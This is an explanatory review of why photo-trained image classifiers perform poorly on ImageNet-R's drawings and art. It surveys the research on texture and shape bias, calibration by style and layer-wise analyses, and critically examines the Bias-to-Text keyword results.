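The closest thing to a breakdown of accuracy by style comes from Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022). In *Beyond calibration*, they studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and sorted the images into 15 bins by confidence, the softmax probability of the predicted class. Within each bin, they compared the share of correct answers for one style with the share for all styles, then combined the differences across bins. At similar confidence, images labelled deviantart, sketch and art were classified correctly more often than average, while embroidery, cartoons and tattoos were classified correctly less often.

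This comparison shows that the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy for different styles. An answer about a tattoo is less likely to be right than an equally confident answer about a sketch. The comparison does not rank styles by accuracy. Suppose that a network's confidence matches its accuracy over the whole test set, but it gets 40% of sketches right with a confidence of 30%, and 50% of cartoons right with a confidence of 60%. Sketches would come out above average and cartoons below, even though the network gets a larger share of the sketches wrong.

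Plain accuracy by medium is available for a different dataset. *BAM! The Behance Artistic Media Dataset for Recognition Beyond Photography* (2017) uses artworks from Behance, a website where artists show their portfolios. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs of the dataset's object types had an accuracy of 82% on photographs. On art, its accuracy was:

| Medium | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oil paint | 60% |
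| 3D graphics | 52% |
| Graphite | 50% |
| Vector art | 48% |
| Watercolour | 48% |
| Pen and ink | 43% |
| Comics | 32% |

Accuracy falls roughly as the pictures get further from photographs, though watercolour is lower than that pattern would suggest. Comics come last, which fits the poor result for cartoons in the analysis by Perez-Lebel and colleagues. The percentages do not transfer to ImageNet-R, because the classes and the classifier differ from those in the ImageNet-R research. But a spread of 28 points between media makes it unlikely that one overall error rate describes every style in ImageNet-R well.

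The loss was also greater from photographs to comics than in the other direction. A classifier trained only on comics had an accuracy of 62% on photographs, almost twice the photo-trained classifier's accuracy on comics.

Accuracy differs between styles, so the mix of styles in a test affects the result. To save computation, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* uses only ten images per class, taken from each style in turn. This gives rare styles more weight than they have in the full set, so accuracy measured this way is not directly comparable with ResNet-50's 36.1%.

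### Which classes, and which confusions?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not report accuracy by class or which classes the network most often predicts in place of the correct one. Their results therefore don't show whether a network that misclassifies a cartoon tiger tends to call it a leopard, which would be a near miss, or something unrelated, such as a shield.

Anyone with the dataset and a ResNet-50 could estimate the error for each class. For a class of 150 images, the estimate would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points. Splitting the images further by style would leave 3,000 combinations of class and style with an average of ten images each, and some combinations may have none. Ten images are far too few to tell whether the network is worse at origami tigers than at origami lions.

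### How confident are the wrong answers?

A high error rate on renditions would matter less if the network gave its wrong answers low confidence, since a user could ignore them. For this to work, the confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a network's confidence can match its accuracy on average but not within groups of images. Suppose a network is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, and 70% of them are correct, but the images fall into two equal groups, with 60% correct in one and 80% in the other. The network is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, and the errors cancel out in the average. The researchers call the resulting loss the grouping loss.

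They tested 15 network designs for grouping loss. At each confidence level, they used half of the data to find the split of the images, based on the network's internal features, that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They then checked on the other half whether the two groups differed in accuracy. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a substantial amount on ImageNet-R in most of the networks.

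Adjusting the confidence scores of one convolutional network, ConvNeXt Tiny, after training made its average confidence on ImageNet-R match its average accuracy, but the network remained strongly overconfident on some renditions and underconfident on others. When the researchers looked at the images, these groups seemed to differ in style or realism. A rule such as "ignore any answer below 70%" would therefore accept too many mistakes on some kinds of art and reject too many correct answers on others.

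### How well would people do?

Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on ImageNet-R, and there seems to be no published study that has. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on the newer ImageNet photographs collected by Recht and colleagues as on the original ones, so harder pictures could not explain the classifiers' loss on the newer set. ImageNet-R's annotators only confirmed names they were given, which suggests that human error would be far below 63.9% but does not provide a figure. Without a human error rate under the same 200-class rule, it is impossible to say exactly how much of the 56-point gap a perfect recogniser of objects could close.

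## Why does a classifier trained on photographs fail on drawings and art?

A cartoon of a tiger shows flat colour where a photograph shows fur, and its background, colours and proportions are usually different too. Few pictures like it appear in the network's training data. Any of these differences could contribute to ResNet-50's 56-point gap between photographs and renditions, but the loss of texture, such as the tiger's fur, is the explanation with the most research behind it.

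### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, the pattern on an object's surface. Many researchers in the 2010s believed instead that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

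Researchers started with 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They made greyscale versions, black silhouettes and edge drawings from these photographs. People and four networks trained on photographs recognised the greyscale versions about as well as the colour ones. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on edge drawings.

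Networks may fail on silhouettes and edge drawings because of texture bias, since these images have almost no texture. Geirhos and colleagues noted that networks also tend to fail on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, and the experiment could not separate the two causes.

They therefore made 1,280 images in which the shape came from one category and the texture from another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping the first picture's layout. One image has the shape of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

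The usual summary of the results is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that name neither category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, to 42.9% for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image and cannot combine them into a larger shape. With 9 by 9 pixel patches, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

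To see whether a network could learn to use shape instead, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The surface of an object then revealed little about its class, and the BagNet's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2% instead of 76.1%.

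### Where the bias comes from

The same network design can therefore have either bias, depending on its training images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the parts of ordinary training that favour texture in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

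One cause is random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation. The network trains on a random rectangle from each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline, so fur is the more dependable clue. When Hermann and colleagues always trained on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

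Distorting the colours, blurring the images and adding noise also raised the shape bias. The researchers combined these changes one after another and tested each network on ImageNet-Sketch, the set of black-and-white drawings that supplied some of ImageNet-R's images:

| ResNet-50 training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
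| Standard | 19.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 28.1% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 29.0% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 29.8% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 30.4% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 30.5% | 71.1% |

Shape bias more than tripled, but accuracy on sketches rose by only 8.1 points, 5.7 of them from colour distortion alone. The last three changes raised shape bias by 26 points but accuracy on sketches by less than one point. They also made the network worse on photographs, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, a network that favours shape in the cue-conflict test can still fail on most drawings.

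The training objective and the architecture affected texture bias less than augmentation did. Hermann and colleagues tried several objectives that do not use class labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Some lowered the bias and others raised it, but with every objective and architecture, the networks still classified images by texture most of the time.

How much a network relies on texture also depends on the classes it must tell apart. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained networks to distinguish pigs either from cats, dogs and lions or from hippos, walruses and sea lions. Hair distinguishes pigs only from the second group, and weakening the texture in the pig pictures reduced accuracy more for that group. Many of ImageNet's dog breeds have similar shapes, so training on its classes may lead networks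 to pay attention to coats.

A texture-biased network can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about an object's shape from the later layers of their networks than the final answers reflected, so the networks had computed this information but gave it little weight in classification.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict design:

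- The borrowed textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos's team often used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so a "bottle texture" can include recognisable bottles.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture category gets more of it.
- Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

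They also argue that the test measures the wrong thing, because a network might follow texture when the two cues disagree even if it doesn't need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph. To find out how much a network needs each cue, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall (global) shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up the object's parts, or local shape. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people took the same test, each seeing only one version of any picture. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear".

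The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

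The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. This strict rule does not explain the result, because the network still got only 36% of the pictures with disrupted local shape right under the usual rule, which takes the highest-scoring class as the answer.

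The choice of pictures is a bigger limitation. For most categories, the team took the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the test provides little evidence about pictures with weaker cues. All the pictures were also photographs, so the results show what a network loses when someone degrades a photograph, but provide only indirect evidence about how it handles a painting or a plush toy.

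The treatments also differed in strength. By the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A larger drop after shuffling could therefore mean the network depends more on shape, or just that shuffling does more damage.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos's team claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert's team scrambled the global shape. Both results fit a network that relies on details a few dozen pixels wide. Burgert's team counts a detail such as an eye or part of a bottle as local shape, but it could be part of a texture in Geirhos's study.

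### Replies on both sides

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal damage. They describe each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories. Their measure of separability, J, divides the spread between the category averages by the spread within the categories. The damage done by a treatment is then

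SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means no loss of separability, and 0.5 means that half of it has gone.

Researchers reduced texture with a blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

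The matching may not be the only reason for the different result, because Jiang and colleagues also used different treatments from those in Burgert's main experiment. Four of the five networks lost more accuracy from the blur even at one representative setting of each treatment, without any comparison along the SDI scale. The blur also damaged shape, lowering one measure of it to 0.79 of its original value and another to 0.57, so some of the lost accuracy could come from blurred contours.

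Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found more problems with the original cue-conflict images. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's classes, the top answer matched the shape category only 4% of the time and the texture category 21% of the time. Shape bias is calculated from only these matching answers, so it describes a minority of the images. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures also gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

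They made a new set of 6,000 images that show one cue at a time, with ten categories that people know by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they know by texture, such as brain coral. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new set and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This suggests that the network can use either cue when it is clear. But because the new set tests shape and texture on different objects, it doesn't show which cue the network would follow for a tiger, which has both a distinctive shape and a distinctive coat.

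Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias is built into convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. He trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel pictures in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots. When he swapped the patterns, the networks classified the pictures by texture. But a vision transformer and a simple network with no convolutions also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the experiment does not show that convolution is the cause. Kayyam's claim is also hard to reconcile with the letter experiment by Hermann and colleagues, although their networks had to learn shape, while his could solve the training task with either cue.

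Studies still disagree on whether texture or local shape matters more to these networks, and the answer seems to depend on how the images are altered and what counts as texture. They agree more closely that the networks rely on texture more than people do. Even in the experiment meant to refute texture bias, the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost only about 2%.

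### What texture bias predicts for renditions

If networks depend on natural texture, they should do badly on drawings that keep an object's contours but not its surface. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *From photos to sketches* with three pictures of each of 42 objects: a photograph cut out from its background, a line drawing with nearly the same contours, and a looser sketch that changed some of the contours and proportions. A professional artist made the drawings and sketches for the study.

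VGG-16 correctly classified 79% of the photographs (about 33 of the 42 objects), 14% of the line drawings (about 6) and 2% of the sketches (about 1). People named the photographs and line drawings about equally well and did slightly worse on the sketches.

Line drawings preserve local shape well, so the result for them is hard to explain if the network relies on local shape and hardly needs texture. This result and the smoothing experiment are easier to reconcile if the half of the texture that the filter left was enough for recognition. Alternatively, the network may have learned contours only as they appear in photographs, where one surface meets another, and a pen line on blank paper is a different pattern of pixels.

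Singer and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 trained on the repainted ImageNet photographs. It did better than the standard network on line drawings but not on sketches. The improvement on line drawings supports a role for texture.

If networks are biased towards texture, they should do better on ImageNet-R renditions that keep some natural surface detail, and training them to ignore texture should reduce their errors. Hendrycks and colleagues took their results as support for this hypothesis because augmentation that distorts texture helped. For example, adding images repainted in artistic styles to the training data lowered ResNet-50's error by 5.4 points, though most of the gap between photographs and renditions remained.

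The prediction about surface detail has no direct test, because there are no published error rates by style for ImageNet-R. The results for Behance artworks fit the prediction fairly well. A photo-trained classifier did best on oil paintings and worst on comics.

A higher shape bias does not guarantee fewer errors, however. Kim and colleagues report that adversarial training raises the shape preference on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape do. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse on ImageNet-R than the standard network. A shape-bias score is therefore a poor guide to how many renditions a network will recognise, though the result does not show that shape is useless, because the adversarially trained network also did worse on photographs.

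### Missing training data

A simpler explanation is that the network was never trained to label drawings of tigers as tigers. This is compatible with texture bias, since training on photographs alone never penalises a network for relying on fur texture.

If classifiers fail mainly because their training data lacks renditions, more photographs should help little and training images that include art should help a lot. Pretraining ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet-21K hardly helped on ImageNet-R. Pretraining the larger ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images, with their hashtags as labels, lowered its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%.

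Hendrycks and colleagues note that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, but they could not inspect the training images. The Instagram set was also far larger than ImageNet-21K, so any difference in results could come from the amount of data as well as its content. Removing the renditions from a web dataset and retraining is a cleaner way to separate the two effects.

Singer and colleagues changed the training images on a much smaller scale. They froze the earlier layers of a VGG-16 trained on photographs and retrained its last three convolutional layers and its fully connected layers on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per class. The network then did as well on the 42 line drawings as on the photographs. So a fairly small number of drawings was enough, and the features the earlier layers had learned from photographs could support recognition of drawings.

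The retrained network still did badly on the looser sketches, even though they showed the same objects as the line drawings and were also black and white. Training on line drawings may therefore not fix a classifier's errors on embroidery or origami, though the study did not test this.

In the experiments with Behance artworks, a classifier trained on comics did much better on photographs than one trained on photographs did on comics. Neither had seen the medium it was tested on, so missing data alone does not explain why one shift was easier. A plausible reason is that photographs contain most of the outlines found in comics, as well as texture. A classifier trained on comics has to learn from outlines, which it can still find in photographs, while one trained on photographs may depend on texture that comics leave out.

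### Colour, backgrounds and proportions

Many of the line drawings also lack colour, but this does not seem to be a major cause of the errors. When photographs were turned grey, the standard ResNet-50 in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues kept 92% of its accuracy, and the ResNet-50 tested by Jiang and colleagues kept 88%. Both losses are much smaller than the loss on ImageNet-R.

One result suggests that colour still matters somewhat. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, training with distorted colours improved accuracy on sketches more than any later change did. This training may have made the network less dependent on colour or prepared it for unusual contrasts between light and dark.

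Drawings and cartoons also often have plain backgrounds, while an ImageNet photograph of a tiger may show grass or water that helps to identify it. Singer and colleagues put both the cut-out photographs and the drawings on plain grey backgrounds, so the background cannot explain the 65-point difference in accuracy between them. The plain background may have lowered both scores, but they did not test the same photographs with their original backgrounds.

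Geirhos and colleagues tested four networks on objects against white backgrounds, using only images that all four had classified correctly. The networks recognised almost all the objects because of that selection, so the result does not measure the effect of removing the background. ImageNet-R also includes many pictures with detailed backgrounds, such as photographs of sculptures in museums, and nobody seems to have measured how backgrounds affect its error rate.

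Art can also change an object's proportions. A cartoon cat may have enormous eyes and a tiny body, and a plush elephant may have very short legs. If these changes cause many of the errors, cartoons and toys should be harder to classify than realistic paintings. Comics were the hardest medium in the Behance data, but they also have simple surfaces, so texture bias would explain their difficulty equally well.

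The looser sketches by Singer's artist also provide some evidence. Accuracy fell from 14% on line drawings to 2% on sketches, though the drop was not statistically significant with only 42 objects. Retraining on drawings raised accuracy on the line drawings to the level of the photographs, but accuracy on the sketches remained far lower. Altered proportions may be part of the reason, but the sketches also had less detail, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of proportions.

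Jiang and colleagues used warped photographs, which change an object's shape but leave more of its surface intact. ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy at the representative setting, so altered shapes can cause a substantial number of errors even in photographs. Random warping is only a rough stand-in for caricature, though, because cartoonists usually exaggerate the features that make an animal recognisable, which might make it easier to identify.

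Comparing a photograph with a cartoon made from it tests the effect of style better than comparing two unrelated pictures, because the cartoon can keep the original pose and background. ImageNet-R has no such pairs, so its overall error rate cannot show how much texture, colour, background and proportions each contribute.

### Inside the networks

The accuracy figures show that networks fail on renditions, but not where in the network the failure occurs. Singer and colleagues tried to find where VGG-16 begins to process photographs and drawings differently. At several layers, they measured how much the network's internal activity differed between each pair of the 42 objects. They did this separately for photographs, line drawings and sketches, then compared the results.

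If a layer responds similarly to photographs of a cat and a dog, but differently to a photograph of a hammer, it should show the same pattern for drawings of the three. The patterns for photographs and drawings were very similar in the early and middle layers, but less alike in the later ones. This fits the retraining result, since the researchers retrained late layers.

Vision transformers may handle different styles at different depths. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses two-dimensional plots of internal activity to compare real images with paintings, sketches and quick doodles. Sketches formed clear clusters only at layer 12, and the study concludes that different layers remove different amounts of the distribution shift. Such plots can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than a measured change in accuracy.

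If the middle layers of a network treat drawings and photographs alike, a classifier that reads from those layers might do better on renditions. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) tested this idea on several shifted datasets without training on the shifted images. Using the best intermediate layer instead of the last improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points on cue-conflict images and silhouettes, but by only 0.34 points on ImageNet-R.

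Together with the retraining experiment, this suggests that the earlier layers contain the useful information but that the network needs examples of drawings to learn how to use it. However, Singer and colleagues retrained several layers, which could have learned new features as well as a new way of using the old ones.

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how networks respond internally to ImageNet-R. Their method applies to fully connected layers, in which every input has a weighted connection to every output. ResNet-50 has only one such layer, its last. For each image, they marked a connection as significant if its signal was large compared with the total arriving at the same output. For each class, they then calculated the share of images in which each connection was significant.

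Two classes are well separated if they use different connections. Suppose a connection is significant for a share p of shark images and a share q of goldfish images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different the shares are:

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The entropy measures how inconsistent the connection is within one class:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

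If the connection is significant in 80% of shark photographs and 20% of goldfish photographs, the divergence is 0.83 and the entropy for sharks is 0.50. If the shares for drawings are 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to 0.08 and the entropy rises to 0.67. The connection is then much less useful for distinguishing the two animals, and its response to sharks is less consistent.

The averages for three photo-trained networks were:

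| Network | Separation on ImageNet | Separation on ImageNet-R | Entropy on ImageNet | Entropy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 0.299 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.577 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.191 |

Separation fell by 66% to 83% in all three networks. The change in entropy was less consistent. Khaitan and Banerjee write that entropy was higher on ImageNet-R, but their figures show this only for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Entropy was slightly lower for InceptionV3, a convolutional network.

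Some of the fall in separation may have nothing to do with art. In an untrained ResNet-50, separation also fell by about two thirds, from 0.0086 to 0.0031. Both values are tiny, but the fall suggests that other differences between the datasets, such as the number of images per class, can affect the measure.

The weaker separation does not favour one explanation over another. A network could mix up the classes because the fur is missing, because it never learned from drawings, or because the proportions are wrong, and its final layer would look much the same in each case.

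## What keywords come out of the errors on ImageNet-R?

The ten keywords published for ImageNet-R are mostly names for flat artwork, with "hand drawn illustration", "drawing" and "hand drawn" at the top. They come from B2T (Bias-to-Text), a method that looks for words describing what a classifier's mistakes have in common. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Bias-to-Text* and revised the paper for a 2024 conference as *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. They use "bias" to mean any attribute that tends to go with wrong answers, which can include a forest behind a duck or the fact that the duck is drawn.

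### From wrong answers to keywords

Looking through a few hundred mistakes and guessing what they share is slow, and the answer depends on who is looking. Two earlier methods, Domino and Failure Direction, automated part of this work. They represent images as vectors, find regions or directions that contain many errors, and describe these with the closest word on a list prepared in advance. They can return "hand drawn" only if it is on that list.

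B2T avoids the list by generating captions:

1. The classifier labels every image in a test set, and B2T collects the ones it gets wrong.
2. A captioning program called ClipCap writes a short description of each. It feeds CLIP's vector for the image to a language model, which turns it into a sentence.
3. YAKE, a program for finding keywords in text, extracts up to 20 phrases from the captions. It uses simple statistics, such as how often and where words occur, and needs no training examples.
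4. CLIP measures whether each phrase fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

Without the last step, B2T would pick up phrases that are common in the captioning program's output whether or not the classifier is right. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds, ClipCap's captions often included "biological species". The phrase fit the correctly classified images as well as the misclassified ones, so it got a low score.

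That odd phrase probably comes from ClipCap's training data. The version used in B2T was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images and their descriptions in which the compilers replaced many specific names with general terms. Some of the ImageNet-R keywords also sound like web captions. "White vector illustration" could be part of the title of a stock image, and "step by step" suggests a drawing tutorial.

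The keywords therefore reflect how the captioning program describes a picture, which may differ from how somebody made it. Kim, Mo and colleagues also ran B2T on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as snow or frost, where the correct description is known. They got "snow" and "rain" for snow, and "window" and "glass" for frost, presumably because a frosted picture resembles a view through a window.

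Newer captioning programs, including BLIP-2, also produced the most important keywords, though their other keywords differed. Captions were much less useful for medical and satellite images, which differ greatly from ordinary web pictures.

### The CLIP score

For a keyword a, the score in step 4 is

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim(a, wrong) is the mean cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the keyword and its vectors for the misclassified images. The other term is the same mean for the correctly classified images. A positive score means the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

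Suppose a test set has only six images, with these cosines:

| Image | Classifier's answer | Cosine with "illustration" | Cosine with "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a tiger | wrong | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Line drawing of a lighthouse | wrong | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Photograph of a gorilla | wrong | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Photograph of a tiger | correct | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Photograph of a lighthouse | correct | 0.19 | 0.18 |
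| Painting of a goldfish | correct | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The mean for "illustration" is 0.25 over the wrong answers and 0.22 over the correct ones, so its score is 0.03. For "animal" both means are 0.22, so its score is zero. "Animal" does not distinguish the misclassified images from the rest, even if it is a common word in their captions.

For each keyword, B2T also reports the classifier's accuracy on the images whose captions contain it. Suppose ClipCap used "illustration" for the cartoon tiger and the painted goldfish but described the drawing as "a lighthouse on a rock". The keyword's accuracy would be 50%, because the classifier got one of the two images right. The lighthouse drawing would not affect the accuracy, although it helped to raise the score.

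The score is a useful filter, but it is not fully independent of the captions, because ClipCap generates them from CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP also computes the score. If CLIP mistakes embroidery for a printed pattern, the caption and the score can both reflect the mistake.

The published scores are also too large for the formula, because two mean cosines can differ by at most 2. "Hand drawn illustration" scores 2.02 on ImageNet-R, and "ocean" scores 3.41 for the land birds in Waterbirds. Most likely, the code multiplies the cosines by 100, as programs that use CLIP commonly do, and the formula omits this step. A score of 2.02 would then be a difference of 0.0202 in mean cosine, which is plausible because CLIP's similarities between images and texts fall in a narrow range. Multiplying by 100 doesn't change the order of the keywords.

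### The ten keywords

For the ImageNet-R run, the researchers mixed a 10% sample of the dataset, about 3,000 renditions, with the same number of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The mixture was meant to imitate a real collection, in which nobody has separated art from photographs. A standard ResNet-50 then classified the images, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The keywords come from the mistakes on all classes together, so they don't show which objects the network confuses. The analysis of ordinary ImageNet photographs went class by class, which gave more specific results. For example, "cat" was a keyword for the class "toilet tissue" because the network tended to answer "paper towel" when there was a cat in the picture. A 10% sample of ImageNet-R has only about 15 renditions per class, too few to analyse each class separately.

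| Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| hand drawn illustration | 2.02 | 19.4% |
| drawing | 1.61 | about 30% |
| hand drawn | 1.42 | about 20% |
| vector illustration | 1.38 | about 30% |
| tattoo | 1.27 | 12.2% |
| white vector illustration | 1.22 | about 30% |
| illustration | 1.09 | about 20% |
| sketch | 1.02 | about 20% |
| step by step | 0.53 | about 30% |
| digital art | 0.31 | 23.2% |

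The accuracies marked "about" are from *Bias-to-Text*, which rounds them to the nearest ten percent.

The ten keywords overlap. Four contain the word "illustration", and a picture with "hand drawn illustration" in its caption also belongs to the groups for "hand drawn" and "illustration". Most of the keywords are different terms for drawings and flat graphics, with tattoos as the clearest exception.

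The main text of the 2024 version gives "vector art" as an example of a detailed keyword that B2T found on ImageNet-R, but the table doesn't include it. (Vector art consists of lines and filled shapes that a computer stores as geometry, and it usually has clean edges and flat colours.) The closest entry for ResNet-50 is "vector illustration", and one of the tables comparing other models includes "vector art illustration". "Vector art" is therefore probably a shortened or reworded keyword. It has no score or accuracy of its own in the ResNet-50 results.

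### How low are these accuracies?

The ResNet-50 classified 19.4% of hand-drawn illustrations correctly, compared with 52.8% of the whole mixture. But half of the mixture is photographs, which the network classifies much more accurately, so it is fairer to compare the 19.4% with its accuracy on renditions in general.

The researchers do not give that number in the table, but it follows from two others that they do report. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is 76.15%. If x is its accuracy on the renditions, and the mixture is half and half, then

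(76.15% + x) / 2 = 52.8%

which gives x = 29.45%. With samples of about 3,000 images, the estimate could be off by around two points. It is lower than the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues found, as one would expect, since their network only had to choose among 200 classes.

Most of the keyword groups are only a little worse than the 29% average for renditions. Images with "digital art" in their captions are about 6 points below it, and those with "hand drawn illustration" about 10. Several of the groups at "about 30%" may not be below it. Tattoos stand out, at 17 points below the average.

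Even the result for tattoos is uncertain, because the table does not include the number of images in each group. The margin of error would be about 9 points either way if 50 captions contained the word, and about 3 if 500 did. The result does agree with the analysis by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who found that tattoos were among the styles that networks got right less often than their confidence suggested.

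Some captions with these keywords may belong to photographs, such as one of a notebook with a drawing on its cover. If the network classified these photographs as accurately as it usually does, its accuracy on the renditions in the group would be lower than the table shows.

### A high score does not require a hard style

Mixing in photographs also affects the scores. The network gets about 71% of the renditions wrong but only 24% of the photographs. Renditions therefore make up about 75% of its wrong answers and 28% of its correct ones. Any word that fits renditions better than photographs will fit the wrong answers better than the correct ones, even if it has nothing to do with which renditions the network gets wrong.

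Suppose a keyword fits every rendition equally well, and its mean cosine with renditions is higher than with photographs by d. Its score is then

s = (0.75 − 0.28) × d = 0.47d

If d is 0.04, the score is 0.019, or 1.9 after multiplying by 100, which would put the keyword second in the table. A keyword like "art" or "picture somebody made" could in principle score this high without distinguishing easy renditions from hard ones at all.

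The score also depends on how common a style is, because it averages over all the wrong answers. Two imaginary styles illustrate this. Suppose each has a keyword whose cosine is 0.30 with images in that style and 0.20 with everything else:

- A common style makes up 1,000 of the 3,000 renditions, and the network gets the usual 29% of them right. These images are about 25% of all wrong answers and 9% of all correct ones, so the score is about 1.6 after multiplying by 100.
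- A rare style has only 90 images, and the network gets every one wrong. They are about 3% of all wrong answers, and the score is about 0.3.

The common style scores five times as high as the rare one, although the common style is no harder than the average rendition and the network fails completely on the rare style.

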